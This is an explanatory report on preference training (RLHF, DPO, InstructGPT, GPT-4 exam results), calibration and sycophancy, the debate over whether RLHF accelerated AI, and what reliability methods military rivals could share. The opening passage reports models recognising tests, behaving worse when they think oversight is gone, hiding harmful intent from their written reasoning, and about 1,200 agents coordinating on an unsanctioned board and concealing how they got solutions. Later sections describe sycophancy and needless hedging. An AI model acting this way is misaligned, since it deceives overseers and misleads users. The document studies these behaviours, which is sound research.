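Recognizing a test can also make a model's conduct look worse, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may see no harm in lying. To guard against both errors, MASK leaves out obvious role-play and silly examples. It also avoids prompts written by language models, because placeholder names such as "John Doe" or "ABC Company" can give a test away. Zhang and colleagues let agents discover the threat and the opportunity in emails and documents instead of announcing them, and removed the artificial urgency of earlier tests. These precautions reduce the risk but do not show how often models still recognize a test.

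PropensityBench tests agents under six kinds of pressure. In one, the agent is told that oversight is weakening, until nobody reviews its actions and the chance of detection is 0.01%. Agents used forbidden tools more under this pressure, which is consistent with models behaving better when they think someone is watching. But the other five kinds of pressure also increased forbidden tool use, and a permitted tool kept failing in every run, so the result does not isolate the effect of being watched.

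Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion helps only if the model writes its suspicions down. Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes took harmful actions without showing in their reasoning that they understood the situation, and Casey and colleagues excluded their agents' "private thoughts" from the scoring because a model may know that researchers record them. Behaviour outside honesty tests is harder to dismiss. Casey and colleagues cite METR's finding that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that some tried out ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions.

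## Does training on human preferences make models safer or more capable?

It has done some of both. Preference-based fine-tuning further trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In experiments from 2022 and 2023, it made models far more useful and somewhat better behaved, but their average scores on knowledge exams hardly changed. It seems mostly to draw out abilities the base model already has. It has also had drawbacks, such as worse calibration, and people who worry about the risks of AI disagree about whether it reduced those risks more than it sped up AI development.

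### From human judgements to a trained model

The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, a base model that continues whatever text it receives. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a test of spotting harmful answers, and trained the model in three steps.

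In the first step, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning.

In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A separate model, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give each answer a score r, so that

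probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. It predicts that people will choose A over B 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 95% of the time if A scores three points higher. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

In the third step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers without any human involvement. A reinforcement learning algorithm then made high-scoring answers more likely. The team called the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form, the last step maximises the average of

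r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability before this step began, and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty limits how far the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) of Anthropic demonstrated the problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained one reward model on each half of their comparison data, trained a language model against the first, and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, so some of the apparent improvement was not real.

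The answer probabilities that maximise this objective have a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, and the right answer scores one point higher. Training with β = 1 raises the share of right answers to 40%, β = 0.5 raises it to 65%, and β = 0.25 to 93%. But an answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero. Real training only approximates this result, but the formula shows why the method is better at bringing out rare good answers than at creating new ones.

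Developers can also skip the reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. When this expression replaces the scores in the preference formula, the constant cancels, and the result depends only on the language model's own probabilities. Developers can therefore adjust the model directly until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Rafailov and colleagues proposed this method, Direct Preference Optimization, in 2023. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, also mentions a variant by Ethayarajh and colleagues that uses a verdict on whether each answer is desirable instead of comparisons between answers.

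### Why raters reward competence

A contractor who ranks answers to an everyday request mostly ranks them by quality. Suppose a customer asks which of ten invoices are overdue and gets four answers. All four are polite and harmless, but only two list the right invoices, so the contractor ranks those two highest. The reward model learns to score correct answers higher, but it learns nothing about conduct, because the answers did not differ in conduct.

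Ren and colleagues report an argument against treating training on human preferences as safety research: people prefer smarter assistants, so training on preferences between answers that vary in competence trains a model to be generally smarter. They also report the complaint that these preferences are largely about business tasks, such as summarising documents and completing code. InstructGPT's comparison data fits that description. About 46% of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for ideas.

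OpenAI's instructions to its contractors strengthened the effect. During training, contractors put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful, because the team wanted to leave difficult decisions about refusals for later. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. OpenAI acknowledged in its public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that a model trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse.

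Bai and colleagues collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one set of conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with a bank robbery, and picked the worse answer. A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, since a refusal is usually worse than a thorough answer to an ordinary request but better when the request is harmful. Language models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than those trained on both. Preference-based fine-tuning therefore makes models safer only if the comparisons cover harmful behaviour.

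Defenders of preference training distinguish a system's capability from its aimability, meaning how readily people can direct it towards a goal. Ren and colleagues call the distinction empty because human preference benchmarks rank models much as capability benchmarks do. They add that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. But the direct test is to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

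### The experiments of 2022

In the best-known result from InstructGPT, contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the tuned model also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred its answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that showed it how to follow instructions.

Much of this gap exists because GPT-3 often continued the user's prompt instead of following it. When a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next text, and a writing assignment on a web page is often followed by another one. So the comparison doesn't show that the small model had more knowledge than one a hundred times its size.

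A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. So did contractors who judged responses to prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3 models. The result therefore does not seem to come from contractors rewarding their own taste.

The tuned models were also more accurate. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, they invented facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The paper's introduction says they gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, though a later passage calls the improvement small. Measures of bias did not improve.

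The tuned models at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax and worry that developers would avoid any safety method that has one. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. The models then scored higher than GPT-3 on one benchmark, HellaSwag, but still did worse on reading comprehension and translation.

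Bai and colleagues measured how fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness changed the average accuracy of models of different sizes on seven benchmarks of knowledge and language. Small models scored lower after fine-tuning. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher when the prompt contained only the question, and the same when it also contained solved examples. The same fine-tuning improved the programming ability of models already trained on code. A few months earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest interventions bring benefits that grow with model size, without reducing the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues warn that experiments on small models alone could therefore lead to wrong conclusions.

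Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT took about 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, only about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

### Drawing out abilities or adding new ones

OpenAI's announcement says that fine-tuning on human preferences "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with better prompts. Fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training, which, according to the announcement, is too little to teach the model much.

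Three other findings also suggest that fine-tuning did not add knowledge. In Bai and colleagues' large models, the gain appeared only when the prompt contained no solved examples. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so if fine-tuning had added knowledge, the tuned models should have scored higher with them too. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained few examples of either.

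The third finding comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of many exams before and after preference-based fine-tuning. The table shows some of these scores.

| Exam | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Law school admission test | 67.0% | 72.0% |
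| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Advanced Placement art history | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The average rose by only 0.3 points. The largest rise in the table is about 12 points and the largest fall about 7, but the quantitative exam has only 40 questions, so its ten-point gain comes from four answers. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays and other free responses, because the base model is bad at following instructions and would have been at a disadvantage. The comparison therefore leaves out the work on which fine-tuning probably helps most.

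That omission affects any general capability score built from exams. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that question answering and classification, which are easy to score automatically, made up about 18% of what customers used their models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public academic tasks, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Preference-based fine-tuning can therefore make a model much more useful in practice while barely raising its score on a capability index.

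It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can add abilities when it rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained partly finished base models on mathematics and found that a model gained more if it was already more likely to find the right answer in at least one of several attempts. A model that is right in 10% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 97% of the time, so training could improve it a lot just by making its correct answers more frequent. But the paper concludes that whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning ability or only strengthens existing ability depends on the rest of the training process.

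The same study found that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six general benchmarks that did not involve mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. An alignment tax may therefore come more from imitation than from training on rewards, although these experiments did not train on human preferences.

### Calibration and flattery

Chat models tend to be worse calibrated than base models. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in their chat models, though they don't make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

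The formula for the trained model suggests one reason preference training can harm calibration. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β is 0.5, training raises the probability of A to 92%. A is still the top answer and still right 60% of the time, so accuracy is unchanged, but the model is now badly overconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports a related effect in Llama 2. The base model was well calibrated on single wordings of a question, whereas the chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

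It is less certain that the preference step causes the harm to calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning on instructions damaged calibration significantly, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did little further harm. In *SuperHF* (2023), preference training reduced the mean squared calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0162 when it started from the base model LLaMA, but made calibration worse when it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. In the second case, the paper's own method, which repeatedly trains the model to imitate answers that the reward model scores highly, had about half the error of standard preference training (0.0050 against 0.0102). These models were much smaller and older than today's, but the experiments show that the harm depends on how developers train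 the model, and that preference training does not always cause it.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that miscalibration persists because developers don't measure calibration when they train for accuracy. It also cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. Part of the miscalibration may therefore come from the conversational format. Models can still be well calibrated after heavy further training, since the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested on life expectancy stated their chances quite accurately.

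Preference training may also teach sycophancy. If raters like answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement highly, and the language model will learn to agree. The 2026 paper cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that found preference training can increase sycophancy, so that a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, since sycophancy rose with capability even among Ren and colleagues' base models. There are few newer measurements of how much fine-tuning adds to it.

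Instructions to raters can also make a model too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. They suspect that their instruction to reward humility taught the reward model to score hedged answers higher.

### When lost ability looks like lost safety

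A change in what a model can do may also distort measurements of its safety, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They took four small chat models already trained on human preferences, fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks, as a company adapting a model to its own needs would, and tested how this affected their safety.

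The tasks were school mathematics, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science questions, yes-or-no reading questions, and general instructions. After each of five passes through the training data, the researchers measured accuracy and gave the model 1,840 harmful requests from several safety benchmarks. They used Llama Guard, a classifier model, to check the replies for harmful content.

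A model's safety score can worsen because the model has lost the ability to write coherent text. Training two Qwen models on multiple-choice questions raised the share of replies that Llama Guard classified as harmful from 27% to 49% for the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 7% to 36% for the one with 8 billion. When the researchers read the replies, they found that many were a single letter. The models had learned to answer every prompt as if it were multiple choice, and Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

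Weakness had the opposite effect in the tests of AI agents and of country-specific models, because those tests counted failed or irrelevant answers as safe. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the judge scores nonsense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model. High perplexity is a sign that the replies may be too incoherent to judge.

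Even when replies were coherent, whether a model appeared safer depended on the measure. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful replies than before on one benchmark and more on another. Llama Guard judged whether replies were harmful, while a second judge counted whether the model complied with the request. The second judge generally gave higher rates, because a model can answer a risky question safely without refusing. For the smallest model, the two judges often disagreed about whether safety was improving or getting worse.

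The study also gives some idea of what is lost by preserving refusals. SafeLoRA, a method from other researchers, compares the parameters of a base model and its chat version, and treats the difference as the part of the model responsible for safe behaviour. It then alters any later fine-tuning that departs too far from the direction of that difference. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the SafeLoRA version that had the lowest rate of harmful replies.

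| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful replies, ordinary | Harmful replies, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4% | 46.3% | 10.8% | 6.0% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 49.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 72.8% | 78.1% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7% | 67.8% | 5.7% | 6.6% |

Protecting refusals substantially reduced reasoning accuracy in the two Llama models, but it made the smaller Qwen model both more accurate and safer. The larger Qwen model became less accurate with no gain in safety. Some of the accuracy loss was avoidable, since a different SafeLoRA setting for Llama 8B kept 67.8% accuracy in mathematics with only 3.2% harmful replies. The safety gains may also be overstated, because the researchers picked the safest version using the same questions whose results they report. The experiment shows that a safety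 method can reduce reasoning performance, but it tested only small models and doesn't show how often this happens in large ones.

### Did the work speed up AI more than it reduced risk?

Several developers of preference-based fine-tuning worked on it to make future AI safer. Paul Christiano, one of its early developers at OpenAI and an author of the InstructGPT paper, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The post drew a long exchange with critics.

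In Christiano's view, the simplest plausible way to make an AI system behave well is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expects this to fail eventually, because people cannot judge the consequences of everything an advanced system does. But he argues that researchers can't work productively on that failure, or persuade others that it matters, until someone has built the basic version. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques.

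He also thinks that preference training contributed little to AI progress. He believes that training on good example answers works nearly as well, and that commercial developers would have adopted preference training when they needed it. He argues that it would also be unwise to slow AI by keeping it bad at following instructions, because investors and the public would underestimate what the models could do, and progress would be more abrupt when they found out. He guesses that his own work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

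The critics' strongest evidence was ChatGPT. One wrote that preference training was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said offensive or embarrassing things. Preference training gave companies fine control over what chatbots said, so by this account it removed an obstacle to selling them. The critic also feared that a race between Google and Microsoft would draw in less careful developers and make regulation harder.

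Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation and easy for many more people to use, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He compared two OpenAI models released before or alongside ChatGPT: text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. He considered the difference between them real but modest. But another commenter said text-davinci-002 was trained on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so it too had learned from human preferences. The comparison can therefore show only what the reinforcement learning step added, and even that is uncertain because the models may have differed in other ways.

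The critic's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for aggressive replies in early 2023. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning. If so, its failure would show how much the method matters to a commercial product. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

The InstructGPT experiments bear on this dispute, though neither side relied on their numbers. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the fully trained model to one trained only to imitate good answers. This clear improvement counts against the claim that imitation works nearly as well. But the contractors judged only which answer was better, not by how much, and the figure does not show how many customers would pay for the difference.

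The two sides came closer to agreeing when they estimated the effect of an extra $10 billion, though all their figures are guesses. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the increase would be 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that this would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The critic thought the effect was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because the money would go more directly to the most advanced research and might start a race.

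Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on preference training either made no difference, because commercial developers would have invented it anyway, or made the researchers responsible for making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if others would have done it later, and that a negative effect has to be weighed against the positive ones. The reply works, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. If safety researchers gained a year or two to study the method's failures, companies gained the same time to sell products that used it. The net effect then depends on whether safety research used the time better than commercial development did, and neither side of the debate offered a way to measure that.

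Some critics think safety researchers should have left preference training to companies, which had strong reasons to develop it, and worked on the problems it would not solve. Christiano does not count every improvement to preference training as progress on safety. He favours work on tasks that human judges cannot easily assess, failures too rare to show up in training, and cases where a model appears to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users.

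## Which reliability properties could rivals share without passing on capability?

Calibration methods and testing protocols are the easiest to share with a rival. Neither has to make the rival's system more accurate, and a state can share either without revealing much about its own weapons. But both can make a weapon more useful. Commanders who know how far to trust a classifier may let it decide more cases without further review, even if its error rate hasn't changed.

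### Four questions

A state that is thinking of sharing a method for improving some reliability property can ask four questions about that property:

1. Does its score follow capability across existing models? If so, the rival will probably get much of the improvement anyway as its systems advance, and outside help adds less.
2. Can a method improve it while capability stays the same? If not, sharing the method also shares capability.
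3. Would the improvement make a weapon, or software that advises commanders, more usable?
4. What would the sharer have to disclose? It might be a formula, a training recipe, data or access to its own systems.

In the table, M marks an answer based on measurements and I marks an inference.

| Property or method | Follows capability across models? | Improves with capability held fixed? | Makes a weapon or decision aid more usable? | What the sharer must disclose |
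|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | Often closely, but not for every kind of change (M) | Seldom; larger and more varied training data added 1 to 2 points (M) | Yes, it works in more places and weathers (I) | Images from the conditions in question (I) |
| Adversarial robustness | Depends on which models one compares (M) | Yes, though image classifiers usually lose ordinary accuracy (M) | Yes, it is harder to deceive (I) | A published recipe, and perhaps known attacks (I) |
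| Calibration | Weakly to moderately (M) | Yes, by temperature scaling (M) | Yes, commanders can rely on it at a chosen confidence level (I) | A published formula (I) |
| Repeat-run consistency | Little (M) | Sometimes, by a vote among several answers (I) | Yes, its owner can learn which tasks it fails (I) | A simple procedure (I) |
| Honesty | No; larger models lied more in one test (M) | Yes, an instruction raised it in two small models (M) | Yes for an adviser, hardly for a classifier (I) | Instructions or training examples (I) |
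| Preference training | Scores on preference tests do (M) | Exam averages hardly move, but the model becomes much more useful (M) | Yes, for any system that takes instructions in words (I) | A published recipe; the human judgements are the costly part (I) |
| Test metrics and protocols | No, a procedure is the same whatever it tests (I) | Yes, testing leaves the model unchanged (I) | Indirectly, because its owner may trust it and field it sooner (I) | Little for a procedure, more for test data (I) |

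The answers about military use are all inferred from measurements of civilian systems, mostly photograph classifiers, chat models and software agents in simulated workplaces. These results may not carry over to a radar or a missile's infrared camera. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on older satellite images predicted accuracy on newer ones almost perfectly, but accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals predicted almost nothing about accuracy at a new hospital. Battlefield use may well be closer to the hospital case, since the enemy uses unfamiliar equipment and tries to look different from what the software has learned.

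### A target-recognition classifier

For calibration, some arithmetic shows how a method can leave accuracy alone and still have military value. Suppose a rival's drones photograph vehicles and a classifier labels each one military or civilian. The classifier computes a raw score for each label, and its confidence in the higher-scoring label depends on the gap between the two scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)).

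T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. The figures below are invented so that a temperature of 2 exactly corrects this classifier's overconfidence.

| Gap between raw scores | Pictures | Correct labels | Confidence with T = 1 | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 146 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 300 | 264 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 6 | 300 | 286 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 200 | 196 | 99.97% | 98.2% |

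The classifier gets 892 of the 1,000 pictures right at either temperature, so an accuracy test would show no difference between the two versions.

Suppose a commander accepts any label with at least 95% confidence and sends the other pictures to an analyst. At the original temperature, 800 labels pass. Based on their confidence, about six should be wrong, but 54 are. After the correction, 500 labels pass and 18 are wrong, which is the number expected from their confidence.

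Whether the correction makes the rival safer or stronger depends on what the commander did before. A commander who trusted the original figures now acts on 18 unchecked errors instead of 54, but needs analysts for 500 pictures instead of 200. The rival becomes safer but slower. A commander who had learned in an exercise that the figures were wrong was sending all 1,000 pictures to analysts. That commander now needs to send only 500, so the same analysts can cover twice as many vehicles. This adds military capacity but makes mistakes more likely, because 18 errors get through that an analyst might have caught.

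Either commander can now also choose how much risk to accept. One who fears an incident can require 98% confidence, which leaves 200 pictures and about four errors. One in a hurry can accept anything above 88%, which brings back all 800 pictures and their 54 errors, but now the commander knows the risk. Sharing temperature scaling therefore gives a rival something of military value, even though it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy.

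The rival could do without the formula. With only two labels, changing the temperature doesn't change how the pictures rank by confidence, so the rival could count the classifier's mistakes at each gap and set its cut-off directly at a gap of 6. It does need a few hundred or thousand labelled pictures taken in realistic conditions, because a correction fitted in clear weather can leave the classifier overconfident in fog. A state that gave its rival the formula would disclose nothing new, because the formula has been public since 2017. Labelled pictures of military vehicles would help the rival much more, since it could also train on them to make the classifier more accurate.

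### Weighing safety gains against capability gains

One way to screen methods before sharing them comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to reducing existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that researchers who claim to have made AI safer should measure how much their method improves the safety property and how much it improves things that go with general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari game scores. They call capability spillover a "capabilities externality".

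Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to flag an input unlike anything in the training data. Classifiers that are more accurate on ImageNet are also better at it, so a method that only raises accuracy leaves the model no safer than its new accuracy would predict. Other methods improve anomaly detection without adding much accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count those as clear progress on safety. Effective robustness follows the same reasoning, since it counts only accuracy beyond what the line for ordinary models predicts.

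Hendrycks and Mazeika expect training on users' preferences to raise capability, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest modeling more lasting human values instead, such as moral considerations and goods like friendship and knowledge. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty because better accuracy raises capability. Later measurements mostly support this advice. Temperature scaling corrects calibration without changing accuracy, and an instruction to be honest changes a model's answers without adding to its knowledge.

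A state needs a stricter version of the test than an AI developer does. Hendrycks and Mazeika mainly ask that a method improve the balance between safety and capability. Suppose one method raises a safety score by 10 points and a capability score by 2, and another raises safety by 3 points and capability by none. A developer whose competitors will gain those 2 points soon anyway might reasonably prefer the first. A state sharing with a rival has to count the 2-point capability gain as a disadvantage, however large the safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious rule, to avoid adding general capability at all, suits this purpose better.

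Even the cautious rule would allow rivals to share temperature scaling, because the method doesn't change accuracy on ImageNet or any similar test. But for a target-recognition system, a more useful measure of capability than accuracy would be the number of pictures a unit can process per hour at an error rate its commanders accept. In the example, calibration doubled that number for the wary commander.

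Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the objection that safety work gives developers a false sense of security, so they deploy systems earlier. They answer that many companies had no credible safety effort at the time, but accept that the field should watch for the problem later. The objection is stronger between military rivals, because the state that shared the tests would face any weapon its rival deployed earlier as a result.

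### Properties that are harder to share

Hardening a classifier against attack usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, so sharing the method may not add to a rival's general capability and may even reduce it. But sharing can still hurt the sharer if it is one of the attackers. A state that can disguise its vehicles from a rival's sensors loses some of that advantage if it teaches the rival to resist disguise. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend removing vulnerabilities because this makes attacks more expensive and so deters adversaries, but between rivals the deterred adversary may be the one that shared the method.

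Hardening looks like a better candidate for sharing when a system's failure would hurt both sides. If a terrorist group could make one country's early-warning system report missiles that don't exist, the country that appeared to be attacking would be in danger too. That country would have good reason to help its rival resist this kind of deception, and much less reason to help harden a missile's guidance. But the same training recipe works for both, so a state can limit its help to warning systems only by sharing something specific to them, such as examples of false radar signals.

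Robustness to changed conditions is difficult to share for another reason. In Taori and colleagues' tests, training on larger and more varied image collections helped most with natural changes. A state that wanted its rival's software to cope with fog, snow or desert would therefore mostly have to supply images. Those images might show where its own sensors have been and how much detail they capture. They would also let the rival operate in fog, not just avoid accidents in it.

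Consistency can sometimes improve without any gain in accuracy. Suppose software answers yes-or-no questions about intelligence reports, and a single answer is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 66%. If it instead answers each question five times, independently, and reports the majority answer, its success rate rises to 99% on the easier questions and falls to 16% on the harder ones, so its accuracy is still 66%. But its consistency score, by the formula from the Princeton study of agents, rises from 0.45 to 0.76. A rival can then find out which questions the software usually gets wrong and give those to people.

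The result depends on the mix of questions. If the software is right 80% of the time on every question, the same vote raises its accuracy to 94%, so the rival gets a better system as well as a more consistent one. Voting also takes five times as much computing, which may matter on a drone but not in a headquarters.

Honesty hardly applies to a target classifier, because nothing would lead it to misreport what it detects. It matters more for a system that advises people in words. A system that tells a rival's general what they want to hear could make a war look easier to win than it is, and that mistake would harm both sides. But an honest system would also be more useful for planning a war that the rival could win. The evidence on methods for improving honesty is also thin.

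Preference training is the worst candidate for sharing, because most of its measured benefit was in usefulness. It would give a rival that has only a base model most of what it needs to build an assistant for staff officers. A state could limit that benefit by sharing only the comparisons that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. These would do little to make the rival's assistant more useful, because they don't reward thorough answers to ordinary requests, but a military may not want refusal training.

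### Cooperation between rivals on AI safety

The most direct study of what states could share is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), by 22 researchers from universities and policy institutes. They describe four risks:

- Joint safety research could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their harmful abilities.
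- It could help a rival catch up with the state that is ahead.
- It could expose sensitive information about other technology. A joint study of AI cyberattacks, for example, might require each side to describe the weak points of its own digital infrastructure.
- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They give reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard form of preference training, as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. They add that sharing safety advances may also be risky if the other side can use them to make a system more suitable for deployment. Temperature scaling fits that description because it does not change accuracy but gives commanders a reason to use the classifier.

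Bucknall and colleagues then compare four areas of work. They judge verification and protocols less challenging to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise states to avoid the latter two.

Verification means confirming an existing claim about a system. Checking that a model was trained on a particular dataset is verification, while finding out what data it was trained on is evaluation. Confirming a known claim gives neither side a new ability, so the risk of passing on capability is usually small. But a mathematical proof about how a system behaves could reveal properties that its developers did not know about, and inspectors who visit a data centre to check how much computing power it contains may also notice how its owners protect it. A partner who helps design the checks could also build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues think states could counter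 this by developing the checks in public and paying people to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so a rival learns little from them. Bucknall and colleagues worry more that states and companies will use standards bodies to favour their own products, or that politics will weaken the science.

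Infrastructure covers shared computers and research software. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a more capable model, and either side could tamper with the cluster. The researchers think sharing software may add little because so much research software already exists. General-purpose testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, probably reveals little about national systems.

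Evaluations measure what a system can do or how it behaves. They carry more risk because finding a model's best performance may require techniques for drawing it out, and a rival can use the same techniques to get better results. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to think step by step, an instruction that improved results on many tasks and is now built into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to develop that ability measure their progress. Tests of whether a model produces false or biased statements are less risky to share.

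These conclusions are the researchers' judgements, and they did not measure how much any rival had gained from cooperation. Their categories were written for AI safety in general, so they need to be applied carefully to the reliability of weapons. A rule such as "run every task five times and report how often the results agree" is a protocol, and a rival learns little from it beyond the idea. A library of radar images for testing aircraft recognition is evaluation material, and sharing it would reveal what the sharer's radar can see. Reliability tests therefore fall partly in the easier areas for cooperation and partly in the harder ones.

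Even a harmless test protocol may arrive too late to prevent many accidents. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that designers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. A rival that receives the protocol after designing a weapon can find its faults, but many may be expensive to correct. Help at the design stage would prevent more accidents, but both sides would have to discuss designs.

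### Two arguments for sharing anyway

Many of these methods, including temperature scaling, adversarial training and preference training, are already public, so a government that shares them gives its rival almost nothing. Researchers in the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, also collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China has been the largest foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety papers since 2017, although most such papers have no foreign author.

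The argument is sound, but it weakens the case for sharing as much as the case against it. If the rival's engineers could already read about temperature scaling and did not use it, they probably had some reason other than not knowing the formula, and sending it to them won't prevent many accidents. Governments could offer things that publications don't, such as evidence that the method works on military sensors, engineers to help install it, or officers to persuade their counterparts to use it. This help would prevent more accidents than a formula would, but it would also do more to help the rival field a weapon that works.

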